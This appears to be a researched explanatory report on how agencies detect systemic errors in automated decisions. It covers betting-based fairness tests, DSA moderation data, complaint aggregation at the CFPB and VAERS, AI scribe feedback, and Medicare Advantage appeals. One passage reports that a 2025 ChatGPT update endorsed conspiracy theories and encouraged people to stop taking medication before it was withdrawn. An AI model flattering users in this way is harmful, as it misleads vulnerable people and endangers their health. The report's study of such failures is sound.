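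When the two refusal rates are equal, no choice of stakes gives her an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If the agency raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often staff check or how long the test runs.

After the update, the system refuses only the applicant paid fortnightly in about 32% of pairs (0.36 × 0.88) and only the other applicant in about 8% (0.64 × 0.12). At a constant stake of 0.5, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 40 pairs, which takes about six days with 200 fortnightly applicants a month. In practice, she doesn't know when a gap will appear or which group it will harm, and a constant stake tends to drain her wealth while the rates are equal. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, which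 makes the test slower than this calculation suggests. The number of pairs needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

They compared betting with conventional tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating a conventional test without correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. Making the test stricter each time reduced false alarms but delayed detection. At a given rate of false alarms, betting was almost always the fastest.

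The method also works for many groups. With 21 groups, the gambler plays 20 games, each comparing two neighbouring groups on a list, and the threshold rises from 20 to 400. At the constant stake above, this would double the wait to about 80 pairs, a fairly small increase for monitoring 20 comparisons at once.

A gap in refusal rates between groups can have a legitimate cause, such as a real difference in income. Chugg and colleagues' test can allow for this by ignoring gaps below a chosen size. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses such a tolerance for its main test, and considers both auditors who receive only a system's decisions and auditors who also receive more detailed output, such as scores. A test on the detailed output is an approximation, because the fairness requirement concerns the decisions. None of these tests can compare the groups' rates of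 *wrong* refusals unless someone supplies the correct answers.

### When decisions change the outcomes

Even when a log records outcomes, the system may have changed them. Feng and colleagues study a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, so that clinicians can arrange an early follow-up appointment. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without an early appointment. If all 100 get one and this prevents half of the returns, only 20 patients come back. The model then appears in the log to have been right about 20% of the patients it flagged, although it would have been right about 40% without the appointments. A monitor could therefore raise a false alarm about the model because the appointments worked.

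One correction gives more weight to patients who received an unusual treatment for their level of risk. If one high-risk patient in ten goes without an appointment, that patient counts as ten. This works only if some patients receive the unusual treatment, and the more accurate a model is, the more likely clinicians are to follow it in every case. The hospital could instead assign some appointments at random, which guarantees that there are patients to compare but means that some patients get or miss an appointment by chance.

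In simulations with a sudden change after 500 patients, a monitor without any correction was the fastest to detect the change when it affected everyone, partly because the model's apparent performance had already dropped at launch. In some other settings, it was among the slowest. The most reliable approach checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any subgroup, although its results are harder to interpret than a simple accuracy figure. Random assignment sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others.

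Feng and colleagues also mention that a model's performance can lead people to leave a hospital system. The rent-support log could change for a similar reason. If workers paid fortnightly hear that the agency keeps refusing their colleagues, some may not apply, and the number of wrong refusals will fall below 48 even though nobody has fixed the error.

### A public log of moderation decisions

Outside researchers have tried some of these methods on a very large public log created by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to submit data on each of their moderation actions in the EU (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023, *The DSA Transparency Database*). Each entry, called a statement of reasons, covers one decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Big data,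 small answers* that the database falls short of its three purposes, which they list as transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion entries from eight platforms over the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. The platforms had told regulators that they were taking special measures, but the researchers found no meaningful change in the number or speed of decisions. They then examined eight of the largest spikes and could link only one to the elections. In that spike, in September 2024, LinkedIn acted against many comments containing election misinformation, most of them about 45 days old. The researchers could make the link because LinkedIn had used a specific label for harm to elections. For a Facebook spike that month, the entries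 cited a broad section of the company's terms, as they did on ordinary days.

The platforms may have acted even if their entries show no visible change. Preventive measures may produce no entries, and vague categories can hide changes in what the platforms remove. On average, the platforms filed 41% of their latest entries under the catch-all label "scope of platform service", compared with 43% when the database began. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) suggests that some of this vagueness comes from the database's own categories, which overlap and fit many platforms' rules badly. That evidence is tentative because the paper's automated classifier agreed only modestly with a single human annotator.

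Some errors were obvious from the entries themselves. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries, about 0.1% of that day's total, that recorded content as moderated before it was published. X reported that people made 99% of its recent decisions without automation, but also that there was no delay between publication and moderation. Tessa and colleagues consider this implausible, particularly because X mainly reported acting against synthetic media, which is hard to detect by hand.

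Other errors appeared only when the database was compared with the summary reports that platforms also publish. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their summaries but no fully automated decisions in the database. Both sources come from the same company, so something must be wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which figure to believe.

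The European Commission standardised the summary reports from July 2025, partly to make such comparisons easier. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first set against 630 million database entries from the second half of that year. All eight platforms still had data quality problems, and some platforms' reports still conflicted with their database entries. YouTube also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, 1.65 times the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign visitors combined, according to official statistics.

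Researchers cannot replay these decisions because the entries do not identify the posts. Brandes found no database field showing whether or how anyone could reproduce a decision. In a sample of 25 entries, one from each of 25 platforms, 18 did not explain in free text why the content broke the rule. One entry had the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for facts. A language model coded this small sample and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact count matters less than the examples. Davy adds in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate. To measure accuracy, someone would have to judge a sample of posts, including some that the platform left up.

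### Errors present from the first day

These methods detect changes over time, or differences between groups, versions and records, so they may miss an error that has affected everyone equally since launch. Suppose the rent-support system had always used wages before tax, although the rules called for take-home pay, and this affected every group about equally. The usual refusal rate of 12% would already include the wrong refusals, so the control chart would not flag them. Every earlier version would make the same decisions in a replay. The tax office's figures would match if they were also before tax, and a test for gaps between groups would find none.

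Recalculating each income from the written rules could expose the error, but only if whoever wrote the check had read the rules correctly. If they had made the same mistake as the provider, every wrong refusal would pass the check. An applicant who compared the rules with her own payslip might notice the problem immediately.

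## How do separate complaints become evidence of a systemic error?

An applicant who spots a mistake in her recorded income can report it, but her complaint concerns one decision. The staff member who handles it may correct that decision without asking whether the system made the same mistake for other people. To find a systemic error, the agency has to connect complaints from people who do not know one another and may describe the same fault in different words.

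### The path of a complaint

In the constructed example, the system treated applicant 4412's fortnightly wage as weekly. She writes to say that her income is below the limit. At intake, staff number the complaint and record the date, the sender and her own words.

The agency then links the complaint to the complainant's decision record. She doesn't mention how often she is paid because she has no reason to think it matters, but the record contains her pay frequency and the version of the software that converted her income. The link lets the agency sort complaints by facts that no complainant mentioned. It also prevents the agency from counting her twice if she both complains and appeals.

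An outside body that collects complaints usually has no such record. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, takes complaints about lenders, debt collectors and credit reporting agencies and passes them to the companies. It depends on what people tell it about themselves, and consumers gave their age in only about 10% of complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

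Staff also code each complaint by type and by cause. The type is the problem as the complainant sees it, such as "income too high". The cause is what an investigator finds, such as a misread pay frequency, so staff should leave the cause field empty until somebody has checked. If they only close the case as "income corrected", complaints caused by the update will look the same as complaints from people who mistyped their wages.

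Consumers who file a complaint with the CFPB pick a product and an issue from a list, and the company later picks a category for its response. In 2025, companies closed 53% of complaints with only an explanation, 37% with non-monetary relief and under 1% with monetary relief. The bureau found that companies' most common categorization error was choosing "explanation" when the consumer had received some relief. Using recorded relief to identify justified complaints will therefore undercount them.

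The codes let staff group complaints by type, but a list of types written in advance has no entry for a fault that nobody expected. Grouping complaints by their wording can help. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes earlier research that found topics in the CFPB's complaints without fixed categories, and later work in which some language models sorted complaints well without any examples. It also cites evidence that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints, and that these complaints differ measurably in language. Software that groups similar texts might therefore group complaints that share only a style.

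Finally, the agency compares the complaints with the reference population, which is everyone subject to the system. Suppose 25% of wrongly refused applicants complain, and 5% of correctly refused applicants do. The 25% is the reporting rate, the share of harmed people who complain or appeal.

| Constructed example, one month | Paid fortnightly | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
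| Wrong refusals | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Other refusals | 24 | 1,176 | 1,200 |
| Complaints about wrong refusals (25%) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Complaints about other refusals (5%) | 1.2 | 58.8 | 60 |
| All complaints | 13.2 | 58.8 | 72 |
| Share of complaints | 18.3% | 81.7% | 100% |

Before the update, the agency received about 60 complaints a month. Chance typically moves such a count by about 8 (√60), so a rise to 72 would hardly attract attention. But the share of complaints from applicants paid fortnightly has risen from 2%, in line with their share of applications, to about 18%.

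The choice of reference population affects how clearly this over-representation shows. If the agency compared complainants with refused applicants instead of all applicants, the group's share of the reference population would be 5.8% (72 of 1,248), because the error itself has added to the group's refusals. The group's share of complaints would then be about three times its share of the reference population, instead of nine times. The CFPB divides each state's complaints by its number of residents. In 2025, Georgia had the most complaints per resident and Vermont the fewest. Residents are a rough reference population for financial products, since people in one state may have more loans than people in another.

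### Settling cases and learning about the system

Correcting individual decisions leaves the system's error in place. If the rent-support agency upholds all 12 justified complaints in a month, the other 36 wrongly refused applicants still have no support, and the system will wrongly refuse another 48 people the following month.

Dai and colleagues use the term "aggregated individual reporting" for an arrangement that also learns from complaints. It has three components:

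- people affected by a particular system report specific experiences of it
- an administrator aggregates the reports over time to find out how the system behaves
- certain results of that evaluation lead the administrator to act

The provider, the deployer or an outside body can be the administrator. A provider knows when it released an update and can withdraw it, but can also ignore what the reports show. An outside body such as a charity can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but may know almost nothing about the system beyond the reports. The rent-support agency, as the deployer, cannot rewrite the software itself, but it knows the make-up of the reference population.

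Many complaint systems have only the first component. Dai and colleagues contrast the CFPB's database with the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. The CFPB passes a complaint to the company, which must answer the consumer, normally within 15 days. Officials use VAERS to look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine, and one report means little by itself. Researchers outside the CFPB have found worrying patterns in its complaints, so the data could support the same kind of monitoring.

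Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from patterns in the CFPB's database. The contrast may be slightly overstated, since the CFPB says it uses complaints to monitor risk in financial markets and set its priorities, and its staff analyse what consumers write. But its published measures of success mostly concern individual cases. In 2025 companies responded on time to 99.6% of the complaints they received, but a company could respond on time while repeating the same error every month.

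Outsiders now have less material for finding such patterns. On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints and charts of the complaint data. Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the bureau as calling the accounts a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". The National Association of Consumer Advocates objects in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* (2026) that the public loses the means to understand patterns in more than 17 million reports. The bureau's description is fair, but it applies to complaints of every kind, including the vaccine reports that have revealed real side effects. One-sided reports can still be useful if the analysis accounts for who sends them.

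Complaints sometimes accumulate without a formal mechanism. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely aggregated these complaints, partly because the fault affected all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A wage-conversion error that affects 48 people a month is unlikely to spread this way.

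### A test for over-represented groups

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a statistical test for the second component. The administrator lists the groups to examine and finds each group's share of the reference population, μ⁰. The group's long-run share of the reports is μ. The administrator also chooses a factor β, and the test looks for groups with

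μ > β·μ⁰.

With β = 2, for example, the test looks for groups that send more than twice their share of the reports.

The groups can also be based on characteristics other than demographics. Dai and colleagues mention grouping by medicine batch, which could reveal a manufacturing fault, and the rent-support agency could use pay frequency, software version or regional office. An applicant can belong to several groups at once.

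Since nobody knows μ exactly, the administrator keeps a running count of each group's reports and flags the group when the count reaches a threshold:

t·β·μ⁰ + C·√(2.07·t·ln(|G|·(2 + log₂ t)²/α))

- t is the number of reports received so far from everyone.
- t·β·μ⁰ is the number the group would have sent on average if it were over-represented by exactly β.
- The rest of the formula is a margin for chance. It grows with the square root of t, so it shrinks relative to the number of reports.
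- C measures how much a single report varies, as a standard deviation.
- |G| is the number of groups on the list. Testing more groups raises the threshold.
- (2 + log₂ t)² allows for checking again after every report.
- α is the highest acceptable probability of ever flagging a group that is not over-represented by β.
- 2.07 is a constant from the mathematical proof.

The finite-sample version sets C to 1/2, the largest possible standard deviation for a yes-or-no outcome, which makes the guarantee exact for any number of reports. The asymptotic version sets C to √(β·μ⁰·(1 − β·μ⁰)), which is much smaller for a small group. It therefore flags groups sooner, but strictly speaking its guarantee holds only as the number of reports becomes very large.

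Suppose the rent-support agency tests 50 groups with β = 2 and α = 0.1. For applicants paid fortnightly, μ⁰ is 0.02, so β·μ⁰ is 0.04 and the asymptotic C is √(0.04 × 0.96) = 0.196. After 40 complaints, the threshold is

40 × 0.04 + 0.196 × √(2.07 × 40 × ln(50 × 7.32²/0.1)) ≈ 1.6 + 5.7 = 7.3.

The group sends 18.3% of complaints, or about 7.3 out of 40, so the agency can expect to flag the group after about 40 complaints. At 72 complaints a month, this takes a little over two weeks. In the finite-sample version, C is 0.5 and the expected wait is about 270 complaints, or nearly four months. By then the agency would have wrongly refused about 180 people.

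The faster version needs a minimum number of reports before it can flag a group. Without one, if the agency's first complaint came from someone paid fortnightly, the count would be 1 and the asymptotic threshold only 0.82, so that single complaint would be enough to flag the whole group. Dai and colleagues set the minimum at 25 in one of their studies and 50 in the other. With a minimum of 50, the agency would have to wait for about ten more complaints than calculated.

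Adding groups to the list delays detection only modestly, because the expected wait grows logarithmically with the number of groups. In the asymptotic version, testing 5,000 groups instead of 50 raises the expected wait from about 40 complaints to 58. The agency can therefore include pay frequency and many other answers from its form without first suspecting any of them. But smaller groups are harder to detect, so if two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test tends to flag the larger one first.

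The reference population also affects detection speed. If the agency used refused applicants as its reference population, the asymptotic version would need about 500 complaints, or seven months, to flag the same group.

The calculation assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same pool, so it would be unreliable if, say, an adviser helped forty clients complain in the same week. Dai and colleagues note that other sequential tests can relax this assumption.

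### From over-representation to harm

A group can send many complaints because the system harms it more or because its members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two explanations with a ratio of reports to harm. If Y means that the system harms a person and R means that the person sends a report, the ratio for the whole population is

ρ = Pr(R)/Pr(Y).

The rate of complaints divided by the rate of harm, Pr(R)/Pr(Y), can exceed 1 because people who have not been harmed may also complain. Within group g, this ratio is ρ_g = Pr(R | g)/Pr(Y | g). The group's relative risk, RR, is its rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone, or Pr(Y | g)/Pr(Y).

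By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation among reports equals its rate of reporting divided by everyone's:

μ/μ⁰ = Pr(g | R)/Pr(g) = Pr(R | g)/Pr(R).

Replacing Pr(R | g) with ρ_g·Pr(Y | g), and Pr(R) with ρ·Pr(Y), gives

μ/μ⁰ = (ρ_g/ρ) × RR.

Suppose the administrator is willing to assume that ρ_g is at most b times ρ. If the group's over-representation is at least β, dividing by ρ_g/ρ gives

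RR ≥ β/b.

Dai and colleagues give the example of a group flagged at β = 1.75. If no group's ratio of reports to harm is more than 25% above average, then b = 1.25, and the system harms this group at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

In the rent-support example, if the 48 wrong refusals are the only harm, ρ is 72/48 = 1.5 and ρ_g is 13.2/48 = 0.275. The group is over-represented by a factor of 9.17 (18.3% divided by 2%), so its relative risk is 9.17 × 1.5/0.275 = 50. Counting the errors directly also gives 50, because the system wrongly refuses 24% of the group and 0.48% of all applicants.

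The agency does not know these ratios. If it assumes b = 1, it can conclude from a flag at β = 2 only that the group's risk is at least twice the average. This lower bound is far below 50, mainly because most of the other complaints come from people whom the agency was right to refuse. If the group might produce twice as many reports for the same harm, b is 2 and the bound falls to 1, so the agency can no longer conclude from the flag that the group suffers more harm than average.

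Dai and colleagues also give a formula for the group's absolute rate of harm. Let T be the share of harmed members who report, divided by the share of the whole population who report, and F the same figure for unharmed members. If T is larger than F, the rate of harm is at least

(β − F)/(T − F).

For the agency, 0.72% of all applicants complain. Among applicants paid fortnightly, 25% of those wrongly refused complain, so T is about 34.7. About 0.8% of the other 152 complain, so F is about 1.1. A flag at β = 2 then implies that the system wrongly refuses at least 2.7% of the group. Replacing β with the actual over-representation of 9.17 gives 24%, which is the group's actual rate of wrongful refusal. In practice, the agency would have to guess T and F, so the formula is mainly useful for seeing how much the answer depends on them.

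### Betting on the next complaint

Dai and colleagues also adapt the betting test that Chugg and colleagues used to compare two groups' decisions. Here the gambler bets on whether the next report will come from a particular group. Her wealth again starts at 1, and after each report she multiplies it by

1 + λ(X − β·μ⁰),

where X is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and the stake λ lies between 0 and 1. The administrator flags the group when her wealth reaches |G|/α, which is 500 for the agency.

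At the full stake of 1, each complaint from an applicant paid fortnightly multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.96, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.96. Her wealth typically reaches 500 after about 69 complaints, which take just under a month to arrive. The actual method takes somewhat longer because the stake again starts at zero. Its guarantee is exact for any number of reports, like that of the finite-sample version, which needs about 270.

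### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried all three versions on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors had begun to publish individual cases in early 2021, and later analyses confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The researchers went through the reports in the order VAERS received them to find out when the test would have flagged young men. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, with α = 0.1. They set β at 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

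Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The asymptotic version needed 34 reports, which it would have reached on 22 February 2021. The betting version needed 61 (23 March) and the finite-sample version 69 (28 March). At β = 3, these figures rose to 70, 80 and 111. Boys aged 12 to 17 were flagged later, after 241 to 530 reports at β = 2, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

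These were real reports of a real side effect, but the researchers already knew what to look for. They selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, and anyone monitoring VAERS at the time would have needed a reason to do the same, such as the doctors' published cases. The reference population was also approximate. Official figures gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two shares to estimate each group.

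The order of the reports probably helped too. The finite-sample version flagged a group after 69 reports in the real order, but when the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, it flagged one within 100 reports in only about 20 of the shuffles. The betting version did so in about 80 shuffles and the asymptotic version in all 100.

### Simulated mortgage complaints

The second study used real mortgage decisions but simulated complaints. An investigation by the news organisation The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even between applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues divided about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, then invented rules for who would complain.

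Under the first rule, the share of refused applicants who complained fell from 90% among those with healthy finances to 10% among those in the worst financial position. Under the second, everyone refused complained. The third reversed the first, so that people with the worst finances complained most, which the researchers consider unlikely. The table shows the number of simulated complaints before the first flag under the first rule, averaged across 100 random orderings.

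| β | Asymptotic version | Betting | Finite-sample version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 85 | 638 | 2,002 |
| 1.4 | 316 | 1,542 | 4,306 |
| 1.6 | 886 | 4,157 | 11,755 |
| 1.8 | 4,959 | 16,425 (99 of 100 runs) | No flag within 40,000 complaints |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting version about 26 times slower. The wait scales roughly with the inverse square of the gap between a group's share of reports and β·μ⁰, so it grows quickly as β approaches the group's actual over-representation. In the rent-support example, the asymptotic version needs about 40 complaints at β = 2 and 150 at β = 4. At β = 8, close to the group's actual factor of 9.17, it needs about 5,900, or nearly seven years of complaints. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and testing again at higher values, which their method allows without weakening the guarantee.

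The flagged groups did generally suffer more harm. Under the first rule, at β = 1.2, the first group that betting flagged had an average relative risk of 1.70. When people with the worst finances complained most, betting needed only 403 complaints, and the average relative risk was slightly lower, at 1.65. The asymptotic version was less dependable under that rule. At β = 1.6, it raised its first flag after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, barely above normal.

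Under the third rule, one group's ratio of reports to harm was 2.7 times the average (b = 2.7). By the bound, a flag at β = 1.6 then guarantees only that the group's relative risk is at least about 0.6, so the group could have experienced less harm than average. The test correctly detected that the group was over-represented among the complaints, but the complaints were a poor guide to harm.

The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the study shows how the test performs if refused borrowers behave in one of these three ways, not how they would really behave. Of the three versions, betting best balanced speed with finding groups that had suffered substantial harm.

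### Reading what people write

The test can find only errors that affect some groups more than others. If the rent-support system had always used wages before tax instead of take-home pay, every group might send its usual share of complaints. The agency could still discover the error by reading the complaints, if enough people wrote that their take-home pay was below the limit.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) grouped complaints at a large US hospital system by content. An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used one such product in 50,123 appointments. They could comment on each draft, but only 55 physicians did, on 467 appointments (0.93%).

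Software first grouped the 467 comments by meaning. It left 148 ungrouped, including some that described clear safety problems, and some of its groups contained only praise or single words. The researchers removed 77 comments that did not concern safety and grouped the remaining 390 again, which produced clearer groups. The largest, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses and misspelled drug names. In a separate survey of 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes, physicians described similar medication problems, although some praised the notes' accuracy.

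The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned problems in sleep medicine, such as missing symptoms of sleep disorders. This group appears to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented very often, as one physician submitted 151 comments, almost a third of the total. The comments show that the scribe had these problems, but not that they were more common in sleep medicine than elsewhere.

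The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping no more than ten safety comments from each physician, which affected five people. A sleep group still appeared, now with 13 comments. At least three of these must have come from someone other than the specialist, so the problem was probably not one person's alone. The selection method may also have helped keep the group in the results, because it kept the comments closest in meaning to each physician's average, and a specialist's most typical comments are likely to be about the specialty.

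A person who complains repeatedly can distort the over-representation test in the same way. If one applicant who is paid fortnightly sent 8 of the rent-support agency's first 40 complaints, the count for fortnightly-paid applicants would exceed the asymptotic threshold of 7.3 even if the software had no fault. The agency should therefore count each disputed decision once, however many letters it receives about that decision.

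Repeated complaints are a much larger problem for the CFPB. It received about 352,000 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, excluding duplicates, and 88% of the 2025 total concerned credit reporting. The CFPB blames part of the increase on credit repair firms and others who use language models and AI agents to send large numbers of duplicate or false complaints. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints on suspicion of fraud, but this is not clear evidence of fraud, because a single credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of the returns and was judging complaints about itself.

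The bureau plans new checks on the identity of complainants. The rent-support agency can make a simpler check, because it knows who applied. If a complaint matches no decision record, staff should find out whether the record is missing from the log before they exclude the complaint from the group totals.

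## Who does not complain, and how far does that distort the figures?

The over-representation test works quickly in the constructed example, but only on the assumption that 25% of the wrongly refused applicants complain. The agency cannot check that percentage against its complaints, which contain nothing about the people who stayed silent. Dai and colleagues note that nobody can estimate reporting rates directly from reports alone. If the true rate is much lower, the software could keep misreading wages for years with little effect on the complaint figures.

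### Why harmed people stay silent

A person has to suspect a mistake before she can complain about it. Suppose one of the 48 receives a letter that gives "income over the limit" as the reason for refusal but leaves out the weekly income of 800 that the system calculated. She has no figure to compare with her payslip and may assume the limit is lower than she thought. If she doesn't know software worked out her income, she is unlikely to suspect a software fault. She also doesn't know that the agency refused 47 other people for the same reason. Dai and colleagues point out that people may not know whether a system treated them wrongly until they can compare their experience with other people's.

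Someone who suspects a mistake still has to find out where to complain, collect her payslips and write a letter, perhaps in her second language or between two jobs. Some people are also afraid to complain. A tenant may worry that a complaint will make the agency re-examine her earlier payments, and a job applicant may not want to annoy a possible employer. A complaint that is made is counted only if it reaches somebody who records it.

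These losses multiply. Suppose half of the remaining people drop out at each of five steps: suspecting a mistake, finding the right office, finding time or help, accepting the risk, and getting the complaint to the right desk. Only about 3% (0.5⁵) complete all five. Even people who face few obstacles often stay silent. In the AI-scribe study, physicians commented on less than 1% of appointments, although many drafts may have needed no comment.

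### The rent-support example with fewer complaints

The table shows what happens as the reporting rate among the 48 falls, if 5% of correctly refused applicants still complain. The last column again uses the asymptotic version of the test, with 50 groups, β = 2 and α = 0.1.

| Share of the wrongly refused who complain | Their complaints per month | Group's share of all complaints | Relative to its 2% of applicants | Complaints needed for a flag |
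|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 18.3% | 9.2 times | about 40 (over two weeks) |
| 10% | 4.8 | 9.3% | 4.6 times | about 310 (five months) |
| 5% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 2.9 times | about 2,900 (four years) |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.5% | 1.8 times | no flag expected |
| 0% | 0 | 2.0% | 1.0 times | no flag expected |

If 5% of wrongly refused people complain, they complain exactly as often as everyone else the agency refuses. This might happen if none of them could tell that their refusal was wrong. The test would then need almost four years of complaints, and by then the agency would have wrongly refused more than 2,200 people.

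At a reporting rate of 2%, the group sends about 3.5% of complaints, or 1.8 times its population share. This is below the 4% needed at β = 2, so the test is not expected to flag the group however long it runs. The group would pass 4% only if its reporting rate were above about 2.6%. Total complaints would also barely change, rising from 60 to 61 a month.

Even with β lowered to 1, so that the test looks for any over-representation at all, it would need about 1,900 complaints, which would take more than two and a half years to collect. It needs so many because complaints from people whom the agency was right to refuse outnumber the justified ones by about 60 to 1. If staff investigate each complaint, they will uphold about one a month, and after three months they may notice that all three came from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. The pattern would be less clear in a real agency, where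 isolated mistakes also affect other applicants.

### Appeals against US health insurers

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Doctors have to get the insurer's approval before providing many expensive services, a step known as prior authorisation. If the insurer denies the request, the patient or the doctor can appeal.

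*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) gives the most recent figures, which are for 2025. KFF, a health policy research organisation, collected data that insurers had to post on their websites by March 2026. Six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. KFF could not calculate the share of denials that people appealed, because insurers have to publish percentages but not the underlying numbers. An insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals does not have to disclose whether it received any.

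The share of denials appealed is available for 2024, from data that insurers submit to the government. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. The 7.7% denial rate is not directly comparable with the 12% for 2025, which leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests and which KFF weighted by each insurer's membership. Insurers with many requests per member tend to deny a smaller share of them, so weighting by members instead of requests probably raises the average.

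People appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials in 2024, and insurers overturned about 93 of those. Appeals don't show how many of the other 885 denials insurers would have overturned. The share of all denials that would be overturned on appeal could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if insurers upheld all 885, to 98%, if they overturned all of them.

### Why the overturn rate does not apply to everyone

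Doctors are more likely to appeal when the patient's case is strong, so the appeal results don't show that insurers wrongly denied about 80% of all 4.1 million requests. Appeals can also add evidence, and KFF notes that some original requests may have lacked the required documents, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable.

Insurers also have their own reasons to reverse a denial on appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and a reversal there harms the plan's official quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant the ones it gets.

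A random sample of denials avoids the first problem because it includes people who did not appeal. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, used this method. The office sampled 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and later excluded ineligible cases. Experts on Medicare's rules reviewed the files, with physicians judging medical need where necessary. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

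The two results together give a rough idea of how often people who did not appeal were right. In 2019, people appealed 75 of every 1,000 denials (7.5%). The sample implies that about 130 of every 1,000 denied requests met the rules. If all 75 appealed requests were among those 130, the other 55 were among the 925 that nobody appealed, which is 6%. If none of the 75 met the rules, all 130 were among the 925, which is 14%. The sample was small, and the calculation combines one week at 15 insurers with a full year at all of them, but 6–14% is far below 80%.

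The inspector general calculated that in 2019 these 15 insurers denied about 85,000 requests that met the rules, assuming the other weeks of the year were similar.

Overturn rates also vary greatly between services. KFF's data on traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, cover 2022, and the Medicare Advantage figures come from more recent reports by the inspector general.

| Programme and service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 100 denials |
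|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare: ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2 |
| Traditional Medicare: hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5 |
| Traditional Medicare: medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| Medicare Advantage: long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13.0 |
| Medicare Advantage: inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13.3 |
| Medicare Advantage: skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1 |

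In each programme, the service with the fewest appeals per denial had the highest success rate on appeal. Perhaps people appealed these denials only when they were almost certain to win, or perhaps the original decisions were worse. The table doesn't show which, though the HHS Office of Inspector General suspects the second explanation for nursing facilities. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the office concludes that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care, and it is concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

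The same review found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Appeals would not have revealed this disparity, because finding it required data on all requests, including those from people who never complained.

### How much of this do computers decide?

None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by staff. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests and suggests that the typical response time of about one day partly reflects AI and electronic processing, but it doesn't estimate how many decisions are automated, and insurers are not required to publish that number. The overturn rates therefore describe insurers' whole decision systems and cannot be cited as the error rate of an AI model.

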